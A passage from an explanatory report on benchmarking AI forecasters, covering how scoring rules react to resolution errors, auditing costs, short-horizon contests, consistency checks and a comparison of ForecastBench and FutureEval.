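Logarithmic scores, which FutureEval uses, make this worse. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1, when a share e of outcomes is reversed. They calculate that the forecaster should never go below 2e / (1 + 2e) or above 1 / (1 + 2e). For e = 2%, the limits are about 4% and 96%. One error can also decide a close contest. If one team gives an event 99.9%, another gives it 95%, and the tester wrongly records that it didn't happen, the first team loses 391 points to the second. Over 99 questions, that moves the average by almost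 4 points, while the professionals' lead in spring was 1.25.

The errors may not be random either. Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in the test by Bosse and colleagues, scoring 0.134 to GPT-5's 0.149. If a model misreads a question's rules the same way when forecasting and when settling the question, its mistake counts as a success. There is no evidence that this happened here, but a tester can avoid the risk by using a different model, or people, to settle the questions.

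Auditing all 1,499 answers by hand would take about 325 hours at the expert's pace of 13 minutes a question. Checking the 131 on which the Gemini agents disagreed, plus a random 100 of the rest, would take about 50 hours. The checkers shouldn't see the forecasts, and the tester should choose which answers to check by a rule fixed in advance, because entrants who could pick which results to challenge would challenge only those that lowered their scores.

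### Faster results

Even a six-month test may finish after developers have replaced the models. One solution is to ask about events in the next few days. Each contest in Metaculus' MiniBench series lasts two weeks and has about 60 questions that software writes and settles. Metaculus acknowledges on its *MiniBench* page that this speed reduces question quality and diversity somewhat. More than half of the bot makers in a Metaculus survey found the series useful for trying out changes.

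It saves less time when the differences are small. When s is 0.10, one round can reliably detect only differences of 0.036 or more, and collecting 784 questions takes 13 rounds, or half a year.

Paleka and colleagues, citing research on financial forecasts, warn that short-range success may not carry over to longer horizons. A forecaster can often do well over two weeks by expecting no change and reading the latest news, but both habits are less useful over five years. The tester can register some long-range questions at the start and report their results separately as the deadlines pass.

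The type of question matters too. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock-market crash, than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Testing conditional questions also requires asking more of them, because each can be scored only if its condition comes true. If that happens 30% of the time, getting 784 scored questions means asking about 2,600.

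Some checks don't require knowing the outcome. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* measures such contradictions by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the measure is

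−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The inconsistency score is zero when p and q add up to 100%. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing the check. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of such question pairs from forecasting platforms.

The models that contradicted themselves more generally had worse Brier scores. On platform questions, the correlation was 0.92 for a check of conditional probabilities and 0.62 for all ten checks together. On questions written from news, the correlation for all ten checks was 0.49, but for the check on opposites it was −0.36, meaning that models with more contradictions tended to have better scores. Errors on a general knowledge exam also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions, so much of the combined result may reflect better models doing better at most things.

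Consistency is also easy to achieve without skill. A forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the checks. When the researchers forced a model's forecasts to agree with one another, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training a small model to forecast reduced contradictions on four of five checks but increased them by 46% on the fifth, which covers opposites. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that coherence also varied strongly with how the tester asked for forecasts.

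*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle simple relations, such as two outcomes that can't both happen, so consistency checks on those relations may no longer separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. More complicated sets of related forecasts still produce contradictions, even in models that pass the simple checks. A tester can use these harder checks to find faults while waiting for outcomes, but not to rank forecasters by accuracy. Their value for long-range forecasting will be easier to judge after 2028, when a set of 900 questions written for this purpose in *Consistency Checks* will have resolved.

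### What the live benchmarks already do

ForecastBench and FutureEval each cover a different part of this design.

| Step | ForecastBench | FutureEval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and AI forecast together | No, the published human forecasts date from July 2024 | Nearly, with bots answering in the last 90 minutes of the professionals' three days |
| Frozen systems | Not verifiable for outside entries, whose prompts are unpublished | Metaculus's own bots only |
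| Record of what each system read | None published for outside entries | Written reasoning, and code or a description on request |
| Runs with the price hidden and shown | For its own models | No |
| Unchanged price as a baseline | Yes, from the due date | No, scores are relative to other forecasters |
| Questions shared by people and current AI | None | 99 in spring 2026 |
| Separate periods | A new round every two weeks | Three seasons a year |

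Prophet Arena instead solves the logging problem by giving every model the same material to read, but that material always includes the price. None of the main live benchmarks runs every entry both with and without the price, and none has compared current AI systems with a current human panel on anything close to 784 questions. At 99 shared questions a season, FutureEval would take almost three years to reach that number, and its developers would have replaced most of the bots by then.
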